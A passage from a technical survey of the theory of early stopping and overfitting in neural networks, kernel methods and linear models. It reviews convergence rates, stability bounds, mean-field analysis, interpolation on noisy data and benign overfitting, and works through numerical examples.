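Each $g_k$ is a deep network with its own random inner weights, and the output weights $v_k$ start at zero. The network of Drews and Kohler from an earlier section has this form. In a later paper (2024), they proved that such networks are universally consistent when the inputs are bounded, meaning that the excess risk goes to zero without any smoothness assumption on $f^*$.

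Rates do require smoothness. A function has smoothness $p=1$ if it is Lipschitz and $p=2$ if its first derivatives are. Kohler and Krzyżak (2025) obtained a rate close to $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $p=1/2$. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, extended this to every $p\ge1/2$, with an excess risk of order

$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)+\epsilon}$$

for any $\epsilon>0$. Apart from $\epsilon$, this is the best possible rate. Unlike the results for the NTK's function space, it uses an ordinary definition of smoothness.

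Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, prove the same rate when the training examples form a sequence whose dependence fades exponentially. In one such series, each value is the previous one divided by $\sqrt2$, plus fresh noise, so values 20 steps apart have a correlation of about 0.001. Training examples about $(\ln n)^2$ steps apart are almost independent, so the dependence worsens the error bound by only logarithmic factors. The new case must be independent of the training sequence, so the theorem does not directly cover forecasting the next value of a series.

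They also show that if the inputs lie on a surface of dimension $d^*$, the rate depends on $d^*$ instead of $d$. For a Lipschitz target whose inputs have ten features but lie on a two-dimensional surface, halving the error takes about 4 times as much data instead of 64 times.

The schedule keeps all the weights close to their start. Leaving out constants, the 2026 version uses

$$\eta=\frac{1}{K^{3/2}\ln n},\qquad t=\frac{K^{3/2}}{\ln n},$$

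so the training time $\eta t$ is $1/(\ln n)^2$. The proof uses the distance bound from earlier, $\sqrt{2\eta t(\widehat R(W_0)-\widehat R(W_t))}$. Because the untrained network outputs zero, the initial risk is the mean squared label. If this is 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.15 for all the weights together, whatever $K$ is. In Kohler's 2025 schedule the training time is even shorter, of order $1/(n\ln n)$.

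Such small movements are enough because the output sums a very large number of terms. If $N$ of the small networks happen to start close to a good approximation of $f^*$, setting each of their output weights to $1/N$ reproduces that approximation. The combined Euclidean length of these changes is $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.001 for a million networks.

However, a huge number of random networks is needed for enough of them to start close to a good approximation. In the 2026 theorem, a Lipschitz target with a single feature needs small networks with 32 inner weights. If each weight had a 1% chance of starting close enough to its ideal value, all 32 would do so with probability $10^{-64}$. The theorem requires $K$ to grow faster than $n^{106}$ in this case, and faster than $n^{3{,}000{,}000}$ with ten features. Both papers emphasise that the network size and the number of updates are polynomial in $n$,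 but with exponents this large, the distinction from exponential growth has no practical value.

The trade-off between fitting more detail and admitting less noise is also different here, because the initial weights set it. The first-layer weights start with sizes up to about $n^{1/(2p+d)}$, which determines how quickly the small networks can vary with the input. A rough count explains the rate. A function that varies over distances of $n^{-1/(2p+d)}$ has about $n^{d/(2p+d)}$ separate values to estimate, and dividing this number by $n$ gives a variance of order $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$. The initial weight sizes therefore depend on the unknown smoothness $p$, while the training time only has to keep the weights near their starting values. Applying the theorem still requires knowing $p$, and $d^*$ for data on a surface.

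Gradient descent changes the inner weights in both theorems, but Kohler notes that the same rate holds if these weights stay fixed and training adjusts only the output weights. The guarantee is therefore for a linear model on random deep features.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Sänger (2024), in *Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent*, study logistic loss and use an explicit constraint. After every update, they project the inner weights back to within distance 1 of their starting values and limit the sum of the output weights to 1. The step size is one over the number of updates. They assume that the class probability has a layered structure like that of a convolutional network, which looks for patterns anywhere in the image. If the probability is smooth enough, the excess classification error is of order $n^{-1/8}$, up to logarithms, regardless of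 the number of pixels. This improves to $n^{-1/4}$ if nearly all images have almost certain labels, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 256 times.

### Proofs based on stability

A training method is stable if replacing one of its $n$ examples changes the result only slightly. A stable method cannot closely fit the noise in individual examples, so its risk on the sample is similar to its risk on new data. Richards and Kuzborskij applied this idea to two-layer networks with smooth units, and Kuzborskij and Szepesvári credit them with a consistency result for early stopping.

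To see how the argument works, train two models from the same start on samples that differ in one example. If the risk is convex and smooth and the steps are small, the shared examples never push the two runs apart. Only the replaced example does, by at most $\eta/n$ times the length of its gradient in each run. For logistic loss, that gradient is at most $G$ times the loss on the example, where $G$ bounds the gradient of the score. Adding up the updates and averaging over samples gives

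$$\mathbb E\left[R(W_t)-\widehat R(W_t)\right]\;\le\;\frac{2\eta G^2}{n}\,\mathbb E\sum_{s<t}\widehat R(W_s).$$

Taheri and colleagues prove nearly the same inequality for deep networks with smooth units, with 2.2 in place of 2 and a slightly larger $G$. The risk is not convex, but in a wide enough network its downward curvature near initialisation is too small to make the runs diverge much.

On noisy data the training loss stays near or above the Bayes risk for a long time, so the sum grows in proportion to $t$. With $\eta G^2=1$, a training loss of 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01 after 100 updates and 1 after 10,000. The optimisation error falls as $D^2/(\eta t)$, where $D$ is the distance from the start to the comparison weights. Both errors are of order $1/\sqrt n$ when $t=\sqrt n$, the stopping time in Taheri and colleagues' theorem for noisy data. The theorem uses a constant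 step size and requires a network with $L$ hidden layers to have a width of order $n^{3L+3}$.

The stability bound is of order $t/n$, whereas the generalisation term of Ji and colleagues is of order $\sqrt{t/n}$ without a set stopping radius. This reduces the number of examples needed for an excess risk of $\epsilon$ from about $1/\epsilon^3$ to about $1/\epsilon^2$. So early stopping does not seem to inherently require the larger number, although the two theorems cover different hidden units.

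Taheri and colleagues bound the risk relative to that of the best weights for the given network, not relative to the Bayes risk. Consistency would also require the risk of those best weights to approach the Bayes risk as the network grows, while their squared distance from the initial weights stays much smaller than $\sqrt n$.

The bound can also hold for training times well above $\sqrt n$, if some weights at distance $D$ fit the training data closely enough. The condition is

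$$\widehat R(W^*)\;\le\;\frac{D^2}{\eta t}.$$

The training loss then falls so quickly that its sum over all updates is at most about $4D^2/\eta$, however large $t$ is. The generalisation gap is at most about $9D^2G^2/n$, which is 0.02 for $D=5$, $G=1$ and 10,000 examples. The proof requires a wide network. With one hidden layer, the network needs at least $(6D)^{10}$ units up to constants, or $6\times10^{14}$ for $D=5$.

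Noisy labels make this extension useless. For large $t$, the condition requires weights that nearly interpolate the sample. Fitting random labels requires $D^2$ to be of order $n$ or more, so the bound $D^2/n$ no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. Long training is safe under this theorem only when a network at a moderate distance can achieve a very low loss.

Taheri and colleagues also estimated the bound from recorded training losses for networks with two hidden layers of a few hundred units, trained on MNIST and on images of clothing. The estimates were well below the trivial level and followed the measured test loss. These results show that the formula can be informative at ordinary widths, but they do not confirm that the theorem applies there, because the researchers could not verify its width condition.

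The table compares the schedules for ten input features, leaving out constants and most logarithms. The first row assumes $r=1$, the second uses the eigenvalue decay given above, and the third is for one hidden layer. The last two rows assume a Lipschitz target.

| | Updates | Step size | Width | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, noisy labels | $n^{0.25}$ | 1 | $n^{4.2}$ | $n^{-0.17}$ |
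| Yang and Li | $n^{0.52}$ | constant | $n^{6.5}$ | $n^{-0.52}$ |
| Taheri and colleagues, noisy labels | $n^{0.5}$ | constant | $n^{6}$ | $n^{-0.5}$, relative to the best network |
| Kohler, independent data | $K^3/\ln n$ | $1/(nK^3)$ | $K$ above $n^{1{,}300{,}000}$ | $n^{-0.17+\epsilon}$ |
| Kohler and colleagues, dependent data | $K^{3/2}/\ln n$ | $1/(K^{3/2}\ln n)$ | $K$ above $n^{3{,}000{,}000}$ | $n^{-0.17+\epsilon}$ |

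### Training as a flow of weight distributions

Hidden units can move much further if the network divides its output by the width $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$. Each unit then has to move by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens, so its features can change. In this network's infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit, a distribution $\mu$ over the weights of single units describes the whole network, and training moves this distribution.

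In *Implicit Regularization of Large Neural Networks via Mean-Field Formulation*, Acciaio, Heiss and colleagues (2026) study early stopping in this limit for two-layer networks trained by gradient flow. They measure movement by the Wasserstein distance $W_2(\mu_0,\mu)$, the smallest root-mean-square distance the units can travel to turn the initial distribution $\mu_0$ into $\mu$.

The training time limits this distance much as before. Along the flow, the empirical risk falls at a rate equal to the units' mean squared speed, so by Cauchy–Schwarz

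$$W_2(\mu_0,\mu_T)\;\le\;\sqrt{T\left(\widehat R(\mu_0)-\widehat R(\mu_T)\right)}.$$

This inequality does not require the units to stay near their start.

Their main theorem on early stopping compares $\mu_T$ with the distribution that minimises

$$\Phi_T(\nu)=\widehat R(\nu)+\frac{W_2(\mu_0,\nu)^2}{2T}.$$

This is analogous to ridge regression with penalty $1/T$, but with the transport distance in place of the length of the weights. By the theorem, if the hidden units are bounded and $T$ is small, $\Phi_T(\mu_T)$ exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times $T$.

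That bound is too weak to show that early stopping selects a regularised solution. The proof places $\Phi_T(\mu_T)$ below the initial risk $\widehat R(\mu_0)$, then shows that the initial risk is within the stated margin of the minimum. Since $\Phi_T(\mu_0)$ equals the initial risk, the untrained network satisfies the same bound.

The true agreement is probably much closer. In one direction of linear regression with $\lambda T=0.1$, the stopped model's value of $\Phi_T$ is 0.02% above the minimum, while the untrained model's is 10% above. Acciaio and colleagues also found that for short training times, finite networks moved about as far as approximate minimisers of a similar objective, which they describe as supportive but not definitive evidence.

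A second theorem concerns training without stopping. If the flow converges to a distribution with the lowest possible empirical risk, that distribution is at the smallest weighted distance from $\mu_0$ among all such distributions. The distance weights each part of a path by the steepness of the empirical risk there. It is therefore zero along any path of distributions that all fit the data equally well, so the theorem does not distinguish between solutions on such a path. In the earlier model $uvx$, the corresponding distance is the same for $u=v=1$ as for $u=4$, $v=1/4$, although the second solution has much larger weights. The theorem also assumes convergence instead of proving it.

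Neither theorem bounds the population risk, so this work does not provide a consistency result, a convergence rate or a stopping time that depends on $n$. Acciaio and colleagues do give a heuristic stability estimate, in which the generalisation gap is of order

$$\frac1n\sqrt{T\left(\widehat R(\mu_0)-\widehat R(\mu_T)\right)} .$$

A proof would have to show that two runs on almost identical samples stay close even after their hidden units have moved far. On a non-convex risk, the distance between the runs can grow exponentially with training time. The earlier proofs rule out this growth by keeping the weights near their initial values.

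## Does training past the stopping point hurt on noisy data?

Researchers have proved that, in several settings, training past the stopping point hurts on noisy data. Showing this requires a lower bound on the risk of the fully trained model, or a calculation of how the risk changes during training, because an upper bound can diverge even when the risk does not. Such evidence exists for networks with one input, for linear classifiers with many inputs and, less rigorously, for wide networks that learn features. The size of the harm depends heavily on how one measures the error.

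### Interpolation with one input

Ji and colleagues prove a negative result about classifiers that interpolate locally, such as the nearest-neighbour rule. Such a classifier reproduces every training label, and where two neighbouring points share a label, it predicts that label everywhere between them.

We can calculate how much interpolation raises the error rate for the coin label from the first section, which is $+1$ with probability 0.8 at every input. Suppose the inputs are spread at random over the interval from 0 to 1. Two neighbouring points both have the wrong label, $-1$, with probability $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. The labels do not depend on where the points lie, so the gaps between such pairs cover about 4% of the interval. A local interpolator predicts $-1$ there and is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. This adds $0.04\times0.6=0.024$ to its error rate, which is therefore at least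 22.4%. More data makes each gap shorter but adds more of them, so the 4% does not shrink.

The actual error can be higher, because another 32% of the gaps have one label of each kind. The nearest-neighbour rule splits these gaps at the midpoint, which accounts for the rest of its 32% error rate.

The general result, Proposition 1.3, shows that every local interpolator's error rate exceeds the lowest possible error rate by at least a constant $c$, with high probability once the sample is large enough. It assumes that the inputs have a continuous distribution, that the true probability $p(x)$ is continuous, and that $p(x)$ differs from 0, 1/2 and 1 on a set of inputs with positive probability. These values are excluded because the labels have no noise at 0 and 1, and every prediction is equally good at 1/2.

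The proof uses a small interval on which $p(x)$ stays away from those three values. As with the coin, a fixed fraction of neighbouring pairs there have two wrong labels. These pairs might lie unusually close together, so the proof also shows that few gaps are much shorter than $1/n$. The wrong pairs therefore cover a constant share of the inputs.

This general argument gives a far smaller constant than the coin calculation suggests. One step uses $(1-c_1)^2$ as the lower bound on the probability of two wrong labels, but the correct bound is $c_1^2$, where $c_1$ measures how far $p(x)$ stays from the excluded values. Correcting this error reduces the guaranteed excess for the coin from 0.024 to about $2\times10^{-9}$.

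Ji and colleagues do not show that trained networks interpolate locally. A ReLU network could give two neighbouring points the label $-1$ and still predict $+1$ over most of the gap between them. If it did this in nearly every such gap, it would fit the noise with almost no loss of accuracy. Ji and colleagues also stress that the result covers only one input dimension.

### What trained networks do with one input

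Later work by Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) supplies part of the missing step. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* studies two-layer ReLU classifiers with inputs spread evenly over an interval. The true label is always $+1$, and each training label is flipped to $-1$ with probability $q$. Gradient flow trains all the weights on logistic loss.

They start from an earlier result that once gradient flow has trained a network to classify every training example correctly, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. The limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the maximum-margin problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 with the right sign.

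Networks that satisfy these conditions can escape some of the wrong gaps, but not all of them. In any run of five neighbouring points with the label $-1$, at least one of the four gaps must have the prediction $-1$ throughout. A given point starts such a run with probability $q^5$, and a typical gap has length of order $1/n$, so these gaps cover a share of order $q^5$ of the interval. For large samples, the network therefore predicts the wrong label on a share of inputs between

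$$c\,q^5\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\sqrt q,$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants that do not depend on the width.

The upper bound comes from counting label changes. Only about $qn$ neighbouring pairs have different labels, and networks that satisfy the first-order conditions are no more complex than fitting that many changes requires.

For $q=0.2$, the two powers are 0.0003 and 0.45, so the theorem barely constrains the size of the harm. Under the stronger assumption that training converges to a local minimum of the maximum-margin problem, Kornowski and colleagues prove that the share is proportional to $q$. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the share is exactly $q$ in the limit.

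Overfitting is called tempered when the error rate settles above the lowest possible one but stays better than guessing. The logistic risk of these networks, however, goes to infinity as training continues, because the scores grow without limit on inputs where the limiting direction gives the wrong sign.

In regression, how much it hurts to fit noisy data exactly can depend on how error is measured. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) study the two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights that passes exactly through $n$ noisy points, with inputs drawn at random from an interval. As $n$ grows, the network's mean squared error goes to infinity, but its mean absolute error is eventually at most a constant times that of the true function.

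The difference comes from narrow spikes. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would keep every prediction between the labels on either side, but would require a bend at almost every point. The network with the smallest weights uses fewer bends by extending two lines until they meet. Suppose four neighbouring labels are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the function bends upwards at both outer points. The two outer lines then meet between the middle points. If the three gaps are equal, they meet at a height of 1.5. If the outer gaps are a tenth as long as the middle one, they meet at 6.

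A spike of height $H$ requires both outer gaps to be about $H$ times shorter than the middle one, which has probability of order $1/H^2$. The average height is therefore finite, but the average squared height is infinite. By the same rough estimate, the squared error over $n$ points grows only like $\ln n$, so going from a thousand to a million examples would about double it. When the inputs are evenly spaced, no outer gap is short, so the squared error stays within a constant factor of the noise.

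This result is about the smallest weights that interpolate, and nobody has proved that gradient descent finds them in regression. Joshi and colleagues note that earlier experiments with gradient descent produced similar spikes.

### Logistic regression

With many inputs, the clearest results are for linear classifiers. Wu and colleagues' 2025 paper on logistic regression assumes Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model, in which the true probability of $+1$ at $x$ is $\phi(x^\top w^*)$ for some weight vector $w^*$. When the inputs vary in at least $n$ dimensions, the weights of gradient descent grow without limit, and their direction converges to the one that separates the training sample with the largest margin.

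The error rate depends only on the direction of the weight vector, but the modelled probabilities also depend on its length. As the length grows, every probability approaches 0 or 1, so calibration fails even if the direction is perfect.

If the true scores $x^\top w^*$ have standard deviation 1, the best possible error rate is about 32.5%. A classifier whose weights point along $w^*$ achieves this rate whatever their length. But as the length goes to infinity, the root-mean-square error of its probabilities approaches 0.34, and its logistic risk grows without bound, eventually rising by about 0.19 each time the length increases by $\|w^*\|$.

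Wu and colleagues prove that this happens for any limiting direction along which the scores vary. The calibration error then stays above $e^{-Cs}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true scores and $C$ is a constant. This lower bound falls as $s$ grows because the labels become less noisy.

Gradient descent with the right stopping time avoids both failures. The stopping rule uses a shortened version of $w^*$ that keeps only the $k$ components that contribute most to the score. Training stops at the first update that brings the empirical risk down to that of the shortened vector, which the basic inequality guarantees will happen before the weights become much longer than it. Leaving out logarithms and the total variance of the inputs, the excess logistic risk is then at most of order

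$$\frac{\|w^*_{k}\|}{\sqrt n}+\text{the variance of the score that } w^*_k \text{ leaves out},$$

where $w^*_k$ is the shortened vector. If $k$ grows slowly enough with $n$, both terms go to zero. Stopped gradient descent is therefore consistent for every problem of this kind, including those where $w^*$ has infinite length but the scores have finite variance. The rule needs $w^*$, so it gives an oracle stopping time.

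The same paper simulates 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, where the $i$-th eigenvalue is $i^{-2}$ and the first 100 components of $w^*$ equal 1. The excess logistic risk and the excess error rate are both small at a suitable stopping time and rise as gradient descent starts to interpolate.

### How many examples interpolation costs

Since the length of the weights does not affect the error rate, Wu and colleagues compare error rates separately. Their lower bound covers every linear classifier that fits all the training labels. They assume the true score depends on only $k$ directions, with $k$ much smaller than $n$, while the inputs vary in $d$ directions, with $d$ of order $n\ln n$. The $k$ informative directions cannot separate the noisy labels, so a classifier that fits every label must also use the other directions, which only add noise to its scores on new inputs.

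Wu and colleagues state that the excess error rate of any interpolating classifier is then at least of order $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, at a fixed level of confidence. The square root seems to make this bound too strong, because some interpolating classifiers should do better. To build a candidate, we can rescale the inputs to have variance 1 in every direction, then add to the true weights a correction in the uninformative directions that flips the score of each example with a noisy label. Because the examples are almost perpendicular to each other in so many dimensions, a correction with a squared length of order $n/d$ is enough.

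On a new input, this correction changes the score by about $\sqrt{n/d}$. It changes the predicted label only where the true score is about that close to zero, which happens for a fraction of order $\sqrt{n/d}$ of inputs. Each changed label raises the probability of error on that input by only about $\sqrt{n/d}$, because the true label probability there is close to one half. The excess error rate is therefore of order $n/d$, or $1/\ln n$.

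Even with this correction, interpolation needs exponentially more examples than early stopping. If interpolation's excess error rate falls no faster than $1/\ln n$, reaching 0.01 takes about $e^{100}\approx10^{43}$ examples, ignoring constants. For stopped gradient descent, if the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-2}$ and $w^*$ has bounded length, Wu and colleagues' sharper bound gives an excess logistic risk of order $n^{-2/3}$ and hence an excess error rate of at most order $n^{-1/3}$. About a million examples are then enough to reach 0.01, again ignoring constants.

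These figures are for a sequence of problems in which the number of dimensions grows with the sample. If the number of dimensions is fixed, noisy data eventually stop being separable as the sample grows, and no linear classifier can interpolate them. The bound also does not prove that interpolation is inconsistent for error rates, because $1/\ln n$ goes to zero. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the excess error rate of the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches, stays above a positive constant, especially when the eigenvalues fall quickly.

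### Two clusters with flipped labels

In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) identify problems in which early stopping reaches the best possible rate and interpolation cannot. The inputs come from two Gaussian clusters with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The cluster determines the true label, which is flipped with probability $q$ to give the observed label. The best classifier is linear, with weights $w^*=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

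Gradient descent on logistic loss starts at zero and stops at the first update for which

$$\|w_t\|\;\ge\;4\,\|w^*\| .$$

This is the linear counterpart of a stopping radius. It is also an oracle rule, because $\|w^*\|$ is unknown.

The factor 4 comes from the basic inequality, which implies that once $w_t$ is at least twice as long as a comparison vector, the empirical risk of $w_t$ is no higher than that vector's. The comparison vector here is the linear classifier with the lowest population logistic risk. It is a multiple of $w^*$ with length at most $2\|w^*\|$, so twice its length is at most $4\|w^*\|$. The last update can overshoot the radius by at most 1, so the stopped weights also remain short.

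If the $i$-th eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ falls as $i^{-2a}$, with $a>1/2$, the excess error rate at this stopping time is of order

$$n^{-2a/(2a+1)} .$$

This rate comes from balancing two errors. If training learns the directions with eigenvalues above a threshold $\theta$, the directions it misses add about $\theta$ to the error. About $\theta^{-1/(2a)}$ directions are above the threshold, and estimating them adds about that number divided by $n$. The two errors are equal when $\theta=n^{-2a/(2a+1)}$. Buna and colleagues prove that no classifier has a better rate on the hardest choice of $\mu$. When the eigenvalues fall exponentially, the rate is $(\ln n)/n$, which is also optimal.

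For linear classifiers that fit every training label, they prove a lower bound of order $n/d$ when $d$ is much larger than $n$. The bound is of order $1/\ln n$ when $d$ is about $n\ln n$. Unlike the bound of Wu and colleagues, it does not require the signal to lie in a few directions, so it also covers the hardest choices of $\mu$. With $a=1$ and a million examples, the stopped classifier's rate is 0.0001 and the lower bound for classifiers that fit every label is 0.07, ignoring constants.

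The harm depends on the ratio of dimensions to examples. If $d$ is a sufficiently large fixed multiple of $n$, the lower bound does not shrink as $n$ grows, so interpolation is inconsistent. If $d$ grows as $n^2$, the bound is only $1/n$, which does not rule out harmless interpolation.

Buna and colleagues ran gradient descent on 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions with 10% of the labels flipped. Whether the eigenvalues decayed polynomially or exponentially, the median excess error rate first fell and then rose as gradient descent approached interpolation. In further runs with varying sample sizes, the error at the oracle stopping time fell at close to the predicted rates.

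This guarantee covers predicted labels, not predicted probabilities. With 10% of labels flipped, the true probability of $+1$ never exceeds 0.9, but a linear model's predicted probability can get arbitrarily close to 1. No linear classifier matches the true probabilities everywhere, so even stopping at the right time leaves some calibration error.

### Networks that learn features

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, follow training into the regime where the hidden units change substantially. Their network is

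$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and each $w_j$ has length 1. Gradient flow trains both layers on squared loss. The inputs are Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and the label depends on a single direction $u$, plus noise. Learning the task therefore means turning the hidden units towards $u$. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, with $n/(md)$ fixed.

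If the initial size of the second-layer weights $a_j$ does not depend on the width, training has three time scales. Time is scaled so that learning the direction takes time of order 1 at every width.

| Time | Training error | Test error | Size of second-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Falls | Falls with it | Order 1 |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Grows, but stays well below $\sqrt m$ |
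| Order $m$ and beyond | Falls to zero | Rises | Reaches order $\sqrt m$ |

In a simple case where the network's nonlinearity matches the target, the first stage already brings the test error close to the Bayes risk. Montanari and Urbani conclude that the end of this stage is the best time to stop.

Overfitting comes late because it needs large second-layer weights $a_j$. By a classical bound, the network's ability to match random labels is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the average size of the $a_j$. Fitting noise of standard deviation $s$ therefore requires an average size of at least order $s\sqrt{n/d}$. With 10,000 hidden units and $n/(md)=0.3$, this is about $55s$, up to a constant that depends on $\sigma$. After the first stage, the weights grow at a rate of only about $1/m$, so their growth starts to matter at times of order $m$.

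During the last stage, the network fits the noise and also loses what it has learned about $u$, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The overlap between a hidden unit's weights and $u$ falls from order 1 to order $1/\sqrt m$, or about 0.01 for 10,000 units. The test error rises towards that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

This behaviour depends on the initial size of the second-layer weights $a_j$. If they start at order $\sqrt m$, the network first learns only the best linear approximation to the target. The hidden units then move in directions unrelated to $u$, so the test error stays higher than with a small initialisation. If the initial size is above a certain threshold, the network interpolates without a feature-learning stage.

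At a fixed ratio $n/(md)$, overfitting starts later in wider networks. Those networks also have proportionally more data, so this does not mean that widening a network on a fixed sample delays overfitting.

Most of this account comes from dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics. Montanari and Urbani replace the fitting errors, viewed as random functions of the weights, with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. They then derive equations for the training path when $n$ and $d$ are very large, and solve them numerically and by approximation for wide networks. The solutions agree well with stochastic gradient descent on actual two-layer networks with 200 inputs. The numerical solutions do not determine how the length of the overfitting stage scales with width.

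They also prove two results about the original network, both under regularity conditions on the target and on $\sigma$. One shows that the second-layer weights grow at most linearly in time, which limits the gap between test and training error to order

$$\frac{(1+t)^2}{\sqrt m} .$$

The gap therefore stays small as long as $t$ is much less than $m^{1/4}$. The other shows that the network follows the equations for the first stage up to a time of order $(\ln m)^{1/3}$.

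For 10,000 hidden units, these times are about 10 and 2, ignoring constant factors, while the predicted overfitting begins around 10,000. The proofs thus rule out early overfitting in wide networks. The evidence for the later rise in test error and the loss of features comes from the Gaussian approximation and the simulations.

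## When can a network be trained to the end without harm?

Training to the end does little harm if a model can fit the noise without changing its predictions on new inputs much. For linear regression, there are fairly exact theoretical conditions for when this happens, and there are proofs for some two-layer networks on high-dimensional data. For large image classifiers, the evidence is experimental and conflicting.

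### Linear regression with many weak directions

Benign overfitting means a model fits every noisy training label exactly and still has excess risk close to zero. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this is possible under squared loss. If there are more dimensions than examples, many weight vectors fit all the labels. The paper studies the shortest of them, which is the one gradient descent converges to when it starts from zero.

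Suppose the inputs have one strong direction with eigenvalue 1 and 100,000 weak directions with eigenvalue 0.0001 each. The true weight is 1 in the strong direction and 0 in the others, the noise variance is 1, and there are 1,000 examples. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, while the inner product of two such parts is typically about 0.03, so the weak parts are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore correct its prediction for one example with hardly any effect on its predictions for the others or for a new input. Together, the 1,000 corrections add only about $1{,}000/100{,}000=0.01$ to the excess risk. Noise in the strong direction adds another 0.001.

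The weak directions also shrink the strong one, much as a ridge penalty would. This implicit penalty equals the sum of the weak eigenvalues divided by $n$, and Wu and colleagues (2026) state a risk bound for ridge regression that adds it to the explicit penalty. In the example it is $10/1{,}000=0.01$, so the model loses 1% of the true pattern. If the weak eigenvalues were 0.1 each, the penalty would be 10 and the model would lose 91%.

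For general eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the contribution of the noise is, up to constants,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_k}\right),\qquad R_k=\frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

Here $k$, the number of strong directions, is the smallest number for which the remaining eigenvalues add up to at least a constant times $n$ times the largest remaining one. $R_k$ is the effective number of weak directions, which equals their actual number when their eigenvalues are all the same. The example has $k=1$ and $R_k=100{,}000$, which gives 0.011. Overfitting is benign if $k$ is much smaller than $n$, $R_k$ is much larger than $n$, and the sum of all the eigenvalues is much less than $n$ times the largest.

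A fixed problem in infinitely many dimensions rarely meets these conditions, because the eigenvalues must fall slowly enough to leave many weak directions and quickly enough to have a finite sum. For eigenvalues of the form $i^{-a}(\ln(i+1))^{-b}$, Bartlett and colleagues show that the conditions hold only when $a=1$ and $b>1$. Even then the formula gives an excess risk of order $1/\ln n$, or 0.07 at a million examples, ignoring constants. The conditions are much easier to meet if the number of dimensions grows faster than $n$. The main eigenvalues may then fall exponentially, provided the inputs also have a little variance in every direction. The total of this extra variance must be small compared with $n$, though not exponentially small.

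*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to interpolating weights that minimise a norm other than the Euclidean one. It finds that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can behave very differently under such norms. Ordinary gradient descent started from zero leads to the Euclidean case.

Stopping early can still help when overfitting is benign. In the example above, gradient flow stopped at a training time of 7 has learned nearly all of the strong direction and fitted about 7% of the noise. The excess risk is small compared with the noise variance of 1 both here and at interpolation, but stopping early reduces it to about 0.0011, a tenth of its value at interpolation.

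### When the dimension stays fixed

In most applications the number of input features stays the same as the dataset grows. For kernel regression in this setting, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that if the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, the excess risk of interpolation tends to $(a-1)\sigma^2$, so overfitting is tempered in the sense of the previous section.

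Their calculation treats the interpolating model as a ridge regression with an implicit penalty chosen so that the fitted fractions of all directions add up to $n$. If $S$ is the sum of the squared fractions, the expected squared error on new noisy labels is about $\sigma^2 n/(n-S)$. For power-law eigenvalues, $S$ is $(1-1/a)n$, so the error is about $a\sigma^2$. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, $S$ is only about 11, and the excess error is about 0.011. The method comes from statistical physics and is not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with it closely.

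For the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network, with inputs on a $d$-dimensional surface, $a$ is $(d+1)/d$, so the excess risk at interpolation is $\sigma^2/d$. With ten dimensions, a very wide network in the lazy regime trained to the end would have an excess risk of a tenth of the noise variance, however much data it had. A Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power law, and its error grows without limit as $n$ increases, which Mallinar and colleagues call catastrophic.

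Other kernels can avoid this. According to the literature review in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025), Haas and colleagues proved that smooth kernels never overfit benignly in a fixed dimension, but that "spiky-smooth" kernels can, and at the best possible rate. Such a kernel adds a narrow spike to a smooth function, so the fitted model can match a noisy label at a training point and still predict sensibly right beside it. Haas and colleagues extended the idea to wide networks by modifying the activation function, so standard ReLU networks do not get this protection automatically.

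### Networks on high-dimensional data

Nearly all the proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks need the dimension to be well above the number of examples, as *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out. As in linear regression, high dimension helps because the points are almost perpendicular, so memorising one has little effect on the predictions for the others.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, prove that a two-layer network with a smoothed leaky ReLU, trained by gradient descent on logistic loss, drives its training loss to zero and still reaches the minimax-optimal error rate, even when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the labels. With clean labels, a linear rule would separate the data. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, the corrupted examples don't have an outsized effect on training.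 The proof covers networks beyond the lazy regime, but it allows at most about as many examples as input dimensions.

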